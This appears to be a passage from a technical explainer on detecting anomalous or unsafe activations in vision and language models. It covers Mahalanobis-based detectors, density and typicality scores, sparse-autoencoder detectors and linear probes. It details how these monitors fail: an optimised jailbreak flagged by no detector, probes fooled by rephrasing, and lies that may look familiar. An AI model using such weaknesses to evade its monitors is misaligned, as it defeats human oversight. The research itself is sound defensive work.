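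A Gaussian fit predicts that the vectors in each class have nearly equal lengths. In SwinV2-B the lengths varied much more, both within and between classes, and the Mahalanobis distance mostly tracked length. Unfamiliar images with short vectors therefore passed as normal, including plain black and single-colour pictures, which activate the network weakly.

Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every vector by its length before fitting and scoring. This lowered SwinV2-B's miss rate on NINCO to 31.3%. Across 44 image models and five test sets, the average miss rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Three models got slightly worse, two of which were trained with a recipe that already produced regular lengths. The method discards any information in the length itself, so it cannot detect a failure that only makes activations larger. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8).

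In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), Ren, Fort and colleagues addressed a different weakness of Mahalanobis distance. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with other classes. The CIFAR-10 images stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions, both sets of images had similar distances, which made up a large part of the total and obscured the difference.

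Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background term:

relative distance to class k = MDₖ − MD₀.

MDₖ is the squared distance to class k, and MD₀ is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. The two terms nearly cancel in directions where the classes do not differ. The relative version raised AUROC on the photographs from 0.75 to 0.81. Ren and colleagues also tested BERT, an early language model, on requests to a virtual assistant that fell outside the assistant's supported tasks. The relative version raised AUROC there from 0.75 to 0.92. After fine-tuning on the supported tasks, however, plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.979 and the relative version 0.976. Fine-tuning may already have removed most of the directions that carry no information about the classes.

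The subtraction also cancels real anomalies if they lie in directions that all the classes share. It needs at least two groups of normal data. If there is only one group, like the safe conversations to which Feng and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian, MDₖ and MD₀ are identical and every input scores zero. A builder would have to divide normal traffic into groups, for example by task, or collect a broader background set.

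### Which geometry suits the detector

In a study that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Janiak and colleagues investigated why the same detector works on some models and fails on others. They compared 22 pretrained image models from the BEiT v2, MAE, DINOv2, ViT, DeiT3, EVA-02 and CLIP families, which differed in size, pretraining data and fine-tuning. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the normal data, and took unfamiliar images from NINCO, iNaturalist, SSB-Hard, OpenImages-O and Textures.

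With the threshold set to flag 5% of normal images, the average miss rate of the plain Mahalanobis distance ranged from 25.3% for a large ViT to 56.5% for an EVA-02 model. Miss rates varied even more across test sets, with the large ViT missing 2.8% of iNaturalist images and 60.7% of SSB-Hard images. The relative Mahalanobis distance cut the EVA-02 model's average to 36.7% but raised DINOv2's from 33.8% to 41.4%. A model's accuracy at classifying images poorly predicted how well the detector would work on it.

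Janiak and colleagues tested which directions were useful for detection by ranking them by the variance of normal activations and recomputing the miss rate with only the first K or only the last K. Some models came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, while others needed almost all directions. One ViT did best with mainly low-variance directions, the opposite of what Ren and colleagues found for CIFAR. Keeping only the leading principal components would have discarded that model's most useful directions.

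How well a model detects unfamiliar images depends on the spread of the normal scores as well as the average gap between familiar and unfamiliar images, as in the calculations for shifts. In the experiment, one BEiT v2 model had larger gaps than another across many directions but detected unfamiliar images no better.

Two measurements made on normal images alone largely predicted the results. One is local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary around a given point. If the data fill m dimensions locally, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows as rᵐ, so doubling the radius multiplies the count by 2ᵐ. Janiak and colleagues estimated m from each image's 50 nearest neighbours and averaged over the dataset.

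The other measurement, spectral slope, describes how quickly variance falls from one direction to the next within a class. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the variances, sorted from largest to smallest. A slope of −0.01, for example, means that variance falls by a factor of about 2.7 every 100 directions. Models with a lower product of intrinsic dimension and slope (ignoring the minus sign) tended to have a lower miss rate. This held for the plain distance, the relative distance and a version with a single Gaussian for all classes.

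Janiak and colleagues explain the link by splitting each score into two factors, the squared length of the deviation and a stretch factor that depends on the deviation's direction. In the two-coordinate example, (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally long, but their stretch factors are 1/1.8 and 1/0.2. If variances differ greatly between directions, the stretch factor can vary widely among normal points and make them harder to distinguish from abnormal ones. Shrinkage reduces this variation by making the variances more equal.

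The explanation is only partly successful. Janiak and colleagues used intrinsic dimension and two measures of the variance curve to predict how much normal scores vary. The median rank correlation within a model was about 0.54, and the correlations differed greatly between models.

They then used the two measurements to tune the detector. Their radial scaling replaces an activation z with

z / ‖z‖^β,

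which keeps its direction and changes its length from ‖z‖ to ‖z‖^(1 − β). Setting β = 0 leaves the activation alone, and β = 1 gives the length normalisation of Müller and Hein. With β = 0.5, lengths of 16 and 64 become 4 and 8, so the longer vector is twice as long as the other instead of four times. A negative β exaggerates differences in length.

The best β varied widely between models and test sets. Janiak and colleagues chose it without using any unfamiliar images. They computed the product of intrinsic dimension and slope for values of β between −2 and 2, and picked the value at the most pronounced turning point. This was usually a peak, which is surprising because lower products went with better detection across models. They note that a pattern across models need not hold within one, but the main evidence for their rule is then its results.

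| Average miss rate, 21 models and five test sets | No scaling | Unit length | β chosen from normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 38.3% | 37.5% | 37.3% |

Most of the improvement came from plain length normalisation, and choosing β added less than half a percentage point on average. For one large EVA-02 model, the chosen β did worse than either fixed setting, with a miss rate of 40.2% against 37.0% for no scaling. Even in the best average results, the detector missed more than a third of unfamiliar images while flagging 5% of familiar ones.

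### What language models look like

Janiak and colleagues tested only vision models, whose training often sorts images into distinct classes. Activations in language models are organised differently. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) divided the variance in 14 language models by the next token in the text. Excluding one unusual model, differences between ten broad categories of token accounted for only 4–12% of the variance. Differences in context among positions with the same next token accounted for 79–91%. Using a separate mean for each category would therefore remove little of the normal variation, so class-based detectors may gain less from such means on language models than on images.

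Variance can also be spread extremely unevenly across directions. Quemy (2026) found in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* that two directions out of 768 held 90% of the variance in the last layer of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a newer and larger model, 723 of 3,584 directions held 90% of the variance, but in a middle layer a single direction held 99%. The geometry of a detector's input can therefore vary greatly between layers of the same model.

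This concentration of variance undermines shrinkage. In GPT-2 small's last layer, the average variance across all directions is about ten times the average across the 766 minor directions. An α of only 0.1 would therefore roughly double the variance assigned to a typical minor direction and halve its weight.

GPT-2 relies on those minor directions to predict text. When Quemy kept only the 32 leading principal components, which hold 99% of the variance, perplexity rose from 29.3 to 269. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text.) Removing the variation along the top two directions barely raised perplexity. In all six models Quemy studied, keeping perplexity within 5% of normal required 70–90% of the directions. These experiments tested text prediction, not anomaly detection, but they suggest that a monitor built on a few principal components could miss most of what the model computes.

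Some of the unevenness comes from individual coordinates with enormous values. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 openly released models on 5,000 texts. The largest value, about 700,000, occurred in a version of Google's Gemma 3 at a token where the median coordinate had a magnitude of 31. In some Qwen3.5 models, the largest values were only in the hundreds, and model size alone did not explain the differences. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), these values typically occur at a single token position and change little across inputs.

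Very large coordinates cause a problem for length normalisation. In Qwen3-8B, Chen, Tian and colleagues measured a coordinate of 17,664 at a token whose median coordinate was about 3. That one coordinate sets the vector's length, so dividing by the length shrinks a typical coordinate to about 0.0002. All activations with the same large coordinate then end up at nearly the same point. Builders can avoid this by leaving out the affected token position or fitting it separately.

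Estimates of intrinsic dimension are far lower than the number of coordinates. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six language models with 768 to 2,048 coordinates. It uses TwoNN, a method that compares each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Quemy used TwoNN on GPT-2 small and got values in the low teens at every depth, while *Latent Semantic Manifolds* reports a peak of about 22 for the same model. The estimates are therefore approximate even for a single model.

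Data with an intrinsic dimension of 20 can need more than 20 principal components. A circle has one intrinsic dimension but needs two coordinates, and a surface that bends repeatedly can spread over hundreds of dimensions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that a single layer of a Llama model writes mostly to about 500 to 800 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. A Gaussian fitted to a curved surface also covers the empty space around it, so an activation can leave the surface and still have an ordinary Mahalanobis distance, just as a point in the gap between two clusters can have a distance of zero.

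## Choosing a density, neighbour or sparse-feature score

A builder who expects normal activations to form clusters or curved surfaces can replace the single Gaussian with a more flexible method, usually a mixture model, nearest-neighbour distances, a one-class classifier or a normalising flow. These methods differ in what they assume about normal activations and in how fast the amount of data they need grows with dimension.

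### Four alternatives to a single Gaussian

A Gaussian mixture treats normal activations as K groups, each with its own mean, covariance and share π of the data:

p(x) = π₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K).

Fitting alternates between estimating the probability that each reference example belongs to each group and re-estimating each group from the examples weighted by those probabilities. The score is −log p(x). In the earlier example with clusters around (−5, 0) and (5, 0), a mixture of two groups with variance 1 has a density about 134,000 times lower at the empty midpoint than at either centre.

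If 100,000 examples fall into 50 groups, each group has about 2,000, too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates. Builders therefore often estimate only the mean and variance of each coordinate, which is 8,192 numbers per group.

A nearest-neighbour detector scores an activation by its distance to the k-th closest reference example. It assumes no particular shape, only that abnormal activations lie farther from the reference examples than normal ones do. But the number of examples required grows exponentially with intrinsic dimension. In m dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour takes 2ᵐ times as many examples, or about a million times as many when m = 20. Enlarging a reference set from 10,000 to 200,000 examples shortens that distance by 78% in two dimensions but only 14% in 20. The search also takes a lot of computation. Comparing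 one activation with 200,000 others takes about 819 million multiplications, a tenth of what an 8-billion-parameter model performs per token.

One-class classifiers learn a boundary around the normal examples. The one-class support vector machine (SVM) computes a weighted sum of similarities to selected reference examples and raises an alarm when the sum is too low. The similarity between x and y is usually exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), where the builder chooses γ to set how quickly similarity falls with distance. For two independent whitened activations with 4,096 coordinates, the average squared distance is 8,192. At that squared distance, the similarity is 0.44 for γ = 0.0001 and about 10⁻³⁶ for γ = 0.01. With the larger γ, only unusually close examples contribute much to the sum, so the SVM behaves much like a nearest-neighbour detector and has the same need for data.

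Deep SVDD, another one-class method, trains a small network to map normal examples close to a fixed point and uses the distance from that point as the score. The score works only if abnormal examples land farther away, and the training doesn't enforce this. A network that mapped every input to the fixed point would fit the normal data perfectly but couldn't detect any anomalies.

A normalising flow learns an invertible function f that turns the data into a standard Gaussian. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, give the formula for its density:

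log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The first term is the Gaussian log-density of the transformed point. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. For example, if a single coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5, then f(x) = 2x gives it a standard deviation of 1, and the volume term is log 2. Practical flows stack many simple steps. Each step copies half of the coordinates and feeds them to a network that computes how to scale and shift the other half. This makes the step easy to invert, and its volume term is just the sum of the logs of the scale factors.

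Flows can fit complicated shapes, but there is no simple rule for how much data they need. They also assume that the data vary in every direction, because an invertible map cannot flatten a 4,096-dimensional cloud onto a lower-dimensional surface.

### The densest point is not a normal one

Mixtures and flows both produce densities, but in high dimensions a detector that flags only low densities can miss anomalies. In a Gaussian model with 4,096 whitened coordinates, normal activations lie in a thin shell about 64 units from the mean and almost never come near it. Yet the log-density at the mean exceeds that of a typical normal activation by 4,096 / 2 = 2,048, so the mean is about 10⁸⁸⁹ times as dense. The detector would therefore rate the mean as the most normal point.

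Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar problem in real image models. They trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the likelihood of house numbers from SVHN. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower number means a more likely image. Over an image's 3,072 coordinates, the difference is about 3,300 bits. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits, and two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the photographs.

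The volume term accounted for most of the house numbers' advantage, but Nalisnick and colleagues still found the effect in flows whose volume term was the same for every image. They traced it partly to the variances of the two datasets. In the whitened model, foreign data with the same mean as normal data but half the variance have an average squared distance of 2,048 instead of 4,096, so their average log-density is about 1,024 higher than that of normal data. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the general pattern as a preference for "simpler" data.

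Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed checking whether a density is ordinary instead of whether it is high. The typical set contains the points whose value of −log p(x) is close to its average H, called the entropy:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε.

For a whitened Gaussian, the test becomes |D² − d| / 2 ≤ ε. With d = 4,096 coordinates and a 1% false-positive rate, it accepts activations whose squared distance from the mean, D², is between about 3,867 and 4,333, and rejects all others, including the mean itself.

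Nalisnick and colleagues estimate H by averaging −log p over the training data. To set the threshold, they draw many batches from held-out normal data and measure how far each batch average lies from H. Testing batches makes small shifts easier to detect because averaging over 100 activations reduces the spread of D² from 90.5 to about 9. If all 100 carry the earlier shift of 5, which adds 25 to D², the test detects the batch 57% of the time. The gain disappears if only one activation in the batch is abnormal.

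The test detected foreign images in several of the cases where likelihood had failed, though results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models. It also misses any anomaly with an ordinary density. For example, it accepts the point (64, 0, 0, …, 0) because the squared distance is exactly 4,096, even though the first coordinate is 64 standard deviations from the mean.

### Density depends on the coordinates

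Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that better density estimates would not solve the problem. They reason that an invertible change of coordinates loses no information, so with unlimited data it should not affect which cases count as anomalies. But it does affect density, which falls where the change spreads points apart and rises where it brings them together.

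A standard Gaussian in one dimension has density 0.40 at point A = 0 and 0.054 at point B = 2, so B looks more anomalous. Stretching the axis tenfold around A but not around B lowers the density at A to 0.040. A then looks more anomalous, although both points still represent the same events.

Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak assumptions, some invertible change of coordinates makes the density equal to 1 everywhere. Every point then passes the typicality test too. Other changes can produce almost any ranking of the points by density. Density therefore identifies anomalies only if the builder has a reason to prefer one set of coordinates, and Le Lan and Dinh want builders to state that reason.

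Linear changes such as whitening multiply every density by the same constant, so they don't change how activations rank by density. But builders of activation monitors also make nonlinear changes, such as rescaling the lengths of activations or rewriting them as sparse features, and these can change the ranking.

### What density leaves out

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the quantity a detector needs is the probability that an input is foreign, given the input. By Bayes' rule, ranking inputs by that probability is the same as ranking them by

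p(x | foreign) / p(x | normal).

The ratio of the density of foreign inputs to the density of normal inputs avoids Le Lan and Dinh's objection, because changing the coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But computing the ratio requires a density for foreign inputs, and fitting a density to normal data gives only the denominator.

In their simplest example, normal and foreign data follow Gaussians with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2 respectively. Scoring inputs by low density under the correct normal model gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its mean moved far to the left, gives 0.92, because among these data it assigns lower density to points further right, where the foreign data happen to lie. Li and colleagues found the same conflict in image features. When they fitted a mixture with one group per class and then made it worse by moving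 its covariances towards the identity matrix, detection of foreign images improved at every step.

They also measured how much worse detection is when the useful directions aren't known in advance. When they used foreign examples to choose the best few dozen or few hundred principal components, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. The components that helped most with one foreign dataset made detection worse on others. They also point out that typicality has several definitions, which flag different inputs, and that choosing between them can be arbitrary.

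Other recent work reports better results for unlabelled detectors, mainly because it applies them to the internal representations of large pretrained networks. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) reports that likelihood computed on such representations performed about as well as leading methods, but poorly with convolutional image networks. Which network gives the best representation also depends on the type of shift, so *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) combines scores from several networks.

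*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compared a single Gaussian with a local typicality score across 59 pairings of a pretrained model and a task. The local score uses a small diffusion model to estimate the gradient of the log-density at each point, then divides the gradient's squared length by the local curvature. For a standard Gaussian this gives ‖x‖²/d, which is close to 1 throughout the thin shell. The detector flags values that are unusually high or low.

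With weaker models, either detector could perform better, depending on the dataset. As the models improved, both detectors got better and the gap between them nearly vanished, so Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as representations improve. Their language tests, however, measured how well the detectors found unfamiliar inputs, namely requests outside an assistant's supported tasks and text from other collections. A lie in reply to an ordinary request may not be unfamiliar.

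Better representations have not removed the original paradox everywhere. Cao, Lu and Svendsen (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, still found that flows for speech synthesis gave high likelihoods to foreign samples. Li and colleagues found that even the largest image model they tried still had an error of over 5% on a hard test, because some foreign images had features so similar to those of familiar images that no score computed from the features could separate them.

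Similarly, a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar state and fail in a familiar-looking one, so *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines a Mahalanobis distance with a check on whether successive movement plans agree.

### Scoring sparse features

Chen and colleagues instead used the sparse-autoencoder features described earlier as coordinates. Similar inputs tend to share active features, which the researchers call local sparsity. They reasoned that this would let a detector compare each activation with similar safe examples on only a few features.

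The experiments used six language models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. For each model, the safe data consisted of activations from about 206,000 examples, taken at the last token of the model's own response. These examples included mathematics, programming, general knowledge and instructions, as well as the harmless parts of the test benchmarks and the model's refusals of attacks. Fitting used 80% of the safe data, and testing used the rest. About 314,000 unsafe examples covered harmful requests, toxic language and attacks generated by eight methods.

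The simpler of their two detectors uses a frequency mask and works as follows:

1. The autoencoder converts every safe activation into its 16,384 features.
2. A clustering algorithm divides the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters and computes the centre of each.
3. The builder counts how often each feature is active across all the safe examples and keeps only the 25 to 400 most frequent. This selection is the mask.
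4. For a new activation, the detector finds the nearest centre and adds up the absolute differences from it over the kept features.

Suppose the nearest centre is (2, 0, 1, 0), the new activation is (5, 0, 1, 3), and the mask keeps only the first and third features. The score is |5 − 2| + |1 − 1| = 3. It excludes the change in the fourth feature, so this detector can miss a failure that activates only features rare in safe data. Chen and colleagues found that, within clusters, safe and unsafe examples activated nearly the same kept features and differed mainly in how strongly they activated them, but that comparison excludes the features the mask discarded.

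Their second detector learns a separate mask for each cluster and, on four of the models, small adjustments to the autoencoder. It scores each activation by the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Each cell below gives AUROC, then recall at a 5% false-positive rate.

| | Ministral 8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-oss 20B | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency mask | 0.914 / 67.5% | 0.937 / 45.7% | 0.915 / 42.9% | 0.900 / 53.5% | 0.856 / 26.4% | 0.762 / 28.7% |
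| Learned masks | 0.896 / 68.5% | 0.912 / 45.0% | 0.917 / 58.1% | 0.919 / 71.9% | 0.904 / 64.2% | 0.794 / 35.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.892 / 45.8% | 0.913 / 40.9% | 0.914 / 45.8% | 0.843 / 42.1% | 0.901 / 64.1% | 0.756 / 26.4% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.881 / 66.4% | 0.906 / 38.1% | 0.942 / 63.9% | 0.925 / 72.5% | 0.861 / 62.4% | 0.780 / 34.3% |
| One-class SVM | 0.829 / 69.4% | 0.841 / 18.5% | 0.885 / 25.2% | 0.850 / 56.7% | 0.886 / 51.2% | 0.756 / 21.7% |
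| Deep SVDD | 0.389 / 2.2% | 0.475 / 3.6% | 0.389 / 3.8% | 0.535 / 7.8% | 0.665 / 11.6% | 0.507 / 6.3% |
| Supervised probe | 0.993 / 96.4% | 0.972 / 90.5% | 0.993 / 95.7% | 0.990 / 94.8% | 0.983 / 94.2% | 0.982 / 87.6% |

On the five larger models, the learned masks averaged an AUROC of 0.909 and a recall of 62%, compared with 0.903 and 61% for the mixture. The probe's average recall was 94%. Sparse features thus made little difference compared with a mixture on raw activations, but labelled unsafe examples greatly improved recall. Deep SVDD did worse than chance on three models.

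The detectors without labels also relied partly on unsafe data, because Chen and colleagues chose settings such as mask size by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. The choice matters a lot on some models. On Qwen3 with 100 clusters, a mask of 50 features scored 0.38 and one of 200 scored 0.915. A builder with only safe data would have had no direct way to tell which was better.

### How local the structure is, and what the theorem covers

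Chen and colleagues measured effective dimension by counting the principal components that held 90% of the variance among safe examples. A typical cluster had 22 such components for Llama 3, 20 for Qwen3, 17.5 for GPT-oss, and about 36 to 41 for two other models. Without clusters or masks, the first three models had 72, 43 and 78. A covariance matrix for 20 directions has only 210 distinct entries, so a few thousand examples would be plenty to estimate it.

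These low figures come from giving each cluster a mask of its own most frequent features. A detector built on these masks averaged an AUROC of only 0.790 on the five larger models, compared with 0.904 for a single mask shared by all clusters. Low dimension made the normal data easier to describe but did not ensure that the remaining features revealed unsafe behaviour. The shared mask mattered mainly on GPT-oss and Gemma, where it raised AUROC by 0.119 and 0.090. It changed the other results by at most 0.014.

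The accompanying theorem bounds how often a frequency-mask detector fitted to n safe examples disagrees, on new safe inputs, with one fitted to unlimited safe data. One part of the bound is proportional to √(s/(nπ)), so it halves when the number of examples quadruples. Here s is the largest number of kept features that vary within any cluster, and π is the share of safe data in the smallest cluster.

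Finding the right mask requires

n ≥ 8 log(4M/δ) / γ²,

where M is the number of autoencoder features, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and γ is the difference in frequency between the last feature kept and the first one dropped. For 16,384 features and δ = 0.05, a difference of five percentage points requires about 45,000 examples, and a difference of one point requires 1.1 million. Doubling the number of features adds only about 5%. The number of features therefore matters little, but a near-tie in frequency can be expensive.

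The theorem does not bound the clustering errors, which remain in the formula as separate terms and may depend on dimension. It also assumes that the autoencoder is fixed in advance or fitted to an independent sample, but in the experiments it was trained on the same pool of safe data as the detectors. Most importantly, the theorem does not bound recall, which depends on where unsafe activations lie.

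One test used a standard jailbreak method, which optimises text added to a prompt until the model complies. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to Llama 3 and 47 of 50 to the small Qwen2 model. The frequency-mask detector flagged none of them, although the attacker had not tried to evade it.

### New harmless inputs, and the price of the repair

Chen and colleagues then added two harmless collections that were absent from the safe data, one of sentence-completion questions and one of conversations with an assistant. The frequency-mask detector's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, so unsafe examples tended to score lower than harmless ones. With the threshold set to give 5% false alarms on familiar safe data, the detector flagged between 12% and 92% of the new harmless examples. This failure is like the Swahili alarms described earlier.

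Part of the problem was that one threshold did not suit every cluster. On Llama 3, the threshold was higher than every safe score in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe examples, and lower than the median safe score in seven others. The clusters also provided a way to repair the detector, because on every model, half of the new harmless examples fell into at most three clusters and half of the unsafe examples fell into at most nine other clusters.

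The repair replaces the score s in each cluster c with

a_c s + b_c.

Logistic regression fits the two numbers to labelled examples. Chen and colleagues used 1% of the unsafe data, 1% of the new harmless data and half of the held-out safe data. For clusters with few labels, the correction stays close to one fitted to all the clusters together. AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986, and the detector flagged at most 4.1% of the remaining new harmless examples. The learned masks did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.990. With about ten labelled examples of each kind, the frequency-mask detector reached 0.73 to 0.89.

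These results no longer support the claim that the method needs no labels. One percent of the unsafe data is about 3,100 examples, from the same categories of harm as the test. The repair also required examples from the same two harmless collections, so the builder had to know which unfamiliar inputs to expect. The offset b_c can raise the score of every input in a cluster because most of the cluster's labelled examples were unsafe, and a negative a_c reverses the original score.

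The repaired detector is in effect a small supervised classifier with 100 to 400 adjustable parameters, built on clusters found without labels. It is useful because it needs far fewer labelled examples than the full unsafe dataset contains. But its high scores are evidence only about known kinds of harmful and harmless input, and a new kind of either could fall in a cluster whose correction is wrong for it.

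## Training a probe when examples of the failure exist

The ideal score is the ratio p(x | foreign) / p(x | normal), and a density fitted to normal activations gives only the denominator. Labelled examples of a failure let us estimate the numerator too. If failure and normal activations both follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, the log of the ratio is linear in x, so a linear probe can compute it.

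### One direction instead of thousands

Let μ₀ be the mean of normal activations and μ₁ the mean of failures. Each log-density is a constant minus half a squared Mahalanobis distance, so the logarithm of the ratio is

(D₀² − D₁²) / 2,

where D₀ and D₁ are the distances from x to the two means. Both squared distances contain the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which adds up variation in every direction. The subtraction cancels it and leaves

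score = wᵀx + b, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

The offset b depends on the two means but not on x. Statisticians call this rule the linear discriminant. In whitened coordinates, w points from the normal mean to the failure mean, so this is the aimed detector from the earlier calculation. With a shift of 5, it caught 99.6% of failures, while the Mahalanobis distance caught 2%.

Using the inverse covariance matrix can greatly increase the share of failures a probe catches. Suppose two coordinates have variance 1 and covariance 0.8, and a failure adds 2 to the first coordinate only. Goodfire's method weights the coordinates by the difference between the means, so it uses only the first. The shift is then 2 standard deviations, and the probe catches 37% of failures at a 1% false-positive rate. The linear discriminant has weights proportional to (1, −0.8). The failure does not change the second coordinate,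 but that coordinate predicts much of the normal variation in the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.6, so the shift becomes 3.3 standard deviations and the probe catches 84% of failures at the same false-positive rate.

In practice the builder has to estimate the direction from examples. Suppose a failure adds a fixed shift of length 5 to whitened activations with 4,096 coordinates, and the builder knows the normal mean and covariance. The average of n failures is then the shift plus a random error of length about √(4,096/n), which turns the probe away from the right direction.

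| Failure examples | Length of the error | Separation in standard deviations | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.4 | 3% |
| 10 | 20 | 1.2 | 13% |
| 100 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 99% |

Estimating the covariance from 10,000 examples multiplies the separation by 0.77, as it did for the Mahalanobis distance. This would lower recall from 99.6% to about 94% even if the builder knew the shift exactly.

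### Why a perfect fit can mean nothing

A probe with thousands of weights can also fit patterns that do not exist. In 1965 Thomas Cover published a theorem that counts how many ways of labelling p points a flat boundary can reproduce. It assumes that the points are in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line. A linear probe has N = d + 1 adjustable numbers, one weight per coordinate and the offset. The number of labellings it can reproduce is

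C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)].

In a plane, N is 3. Three points have 8 possible labellings, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, so a line can reproduce all of them. Four points have 16 possible labellings, but the formula gives 14, so a line cannot reproduce two of them. If the four points are the corners of a square, those two are the labellings that put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class.

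Orhan (2014) proves the formula in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* by adding one point at a time. Every labelling of the old points that a boundary can reproduce extends to at least one such labelling of the enlarged set. It extends to two if a boundary that reproduces it can pass exactly through the new point, because shifting that boundary slightly can put the point on either side. Requiring the boundary to pass through the new point removes one free parameter, so C(p, N−1) labellings extend to two. This gives C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1), and applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum.

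A linear probe on 4,096 coordinates can fit every labelling of up to 4,097 points. It can fit 98.5% of the labellings of 8,000 points, half of those of 8,194, and about 1.2% of those of 8,400. A probe trained on 1,000 failures and 3,000 normal examples can therefore reach perfect training accuracy even if the labels are random.

*Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) also examined when the training examples determine the label of a new point. A new point is ambiguous if two boundaries can both fit the training data but give it different labels. For random labels that a flat boundary can fit, nearly every new point is ambiguous until there are about two examples per weight. Even with ten per weight, or about 41,000 examples here, Cover's formula leaves 11% of new points ambiguous. Real probes have two advantages that Cover left out. Examples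 of a category tend to cluster, and training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the categories.

The basic safeguard is to test the probe on held-out data, with related examples kept on the same side of the split. If tokens from one conversation appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can score well by recognising the conversation. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, split their data by whole tasks. Their probe had 107,520 inputs and was trained on only 48 tasks. When they shuffled the training labels, it reached an AUROC of 1.000 on the training data but only 0.492 on the test data with the true labels.

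Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights. For the linear discriminant, a common form replaces Σ⁻¹ with (Σ + λI)⁻¹, which limits the influence of directions with little normal variation, much as shrinkage does. As λ grows, the weights approach the direction of the difference between the means. In the two-coordinate example, λ = 1 gives weights proportional to (1, −0.4) and a recall of 67%, compared with 84% without the penalty and 37% for the difference between the means. The penalty lowers recall in this example because the covariance is assumed to be known. When the covariance must be estimated from few examples, the penalty can reduce the error from estimating it.

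A control task trains the same probe on labels that have nothing to do with the target. If the probe also scores well on the control task, its capacity to memorise may explain part of its success on the real task. Li, Fan and Zhuang credit control tasks to Hewitt and Liang.

### Learning what merely accompanies the failure

None of these safeguards helps if a misleading cue appears in both the training and the test data. The weights Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) reflect every average difference between the two classes, whatever its cause. Suppose harmful requests shift whitened activations by 2 standard deviations in one direction because of their content, and by 4 in a perpendicular direction because those in the training data happen to be phrased as commands. A probe that read only the content would catch 37% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. Training produces a probe that relies mostly on the phrasing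 and catches 98%. At the same threshold, it catches only 8% of harmful requests phrased differently and flags 89% of harmless requests phrased as commands.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found both kinds of error in real probes. They trained probes to classify prompts from the last layer's activation at the last token, using seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the training datasets. When they trained probes on ordinary instructions and one set of harmful prompts, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other harmful sets.

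To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8–37% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o paraphrased them to remove the original phrasing, accuracy rose to 83–100%. The probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was 84–100% accurate on the original datasets, so scoring well on them required little understanding of harm.

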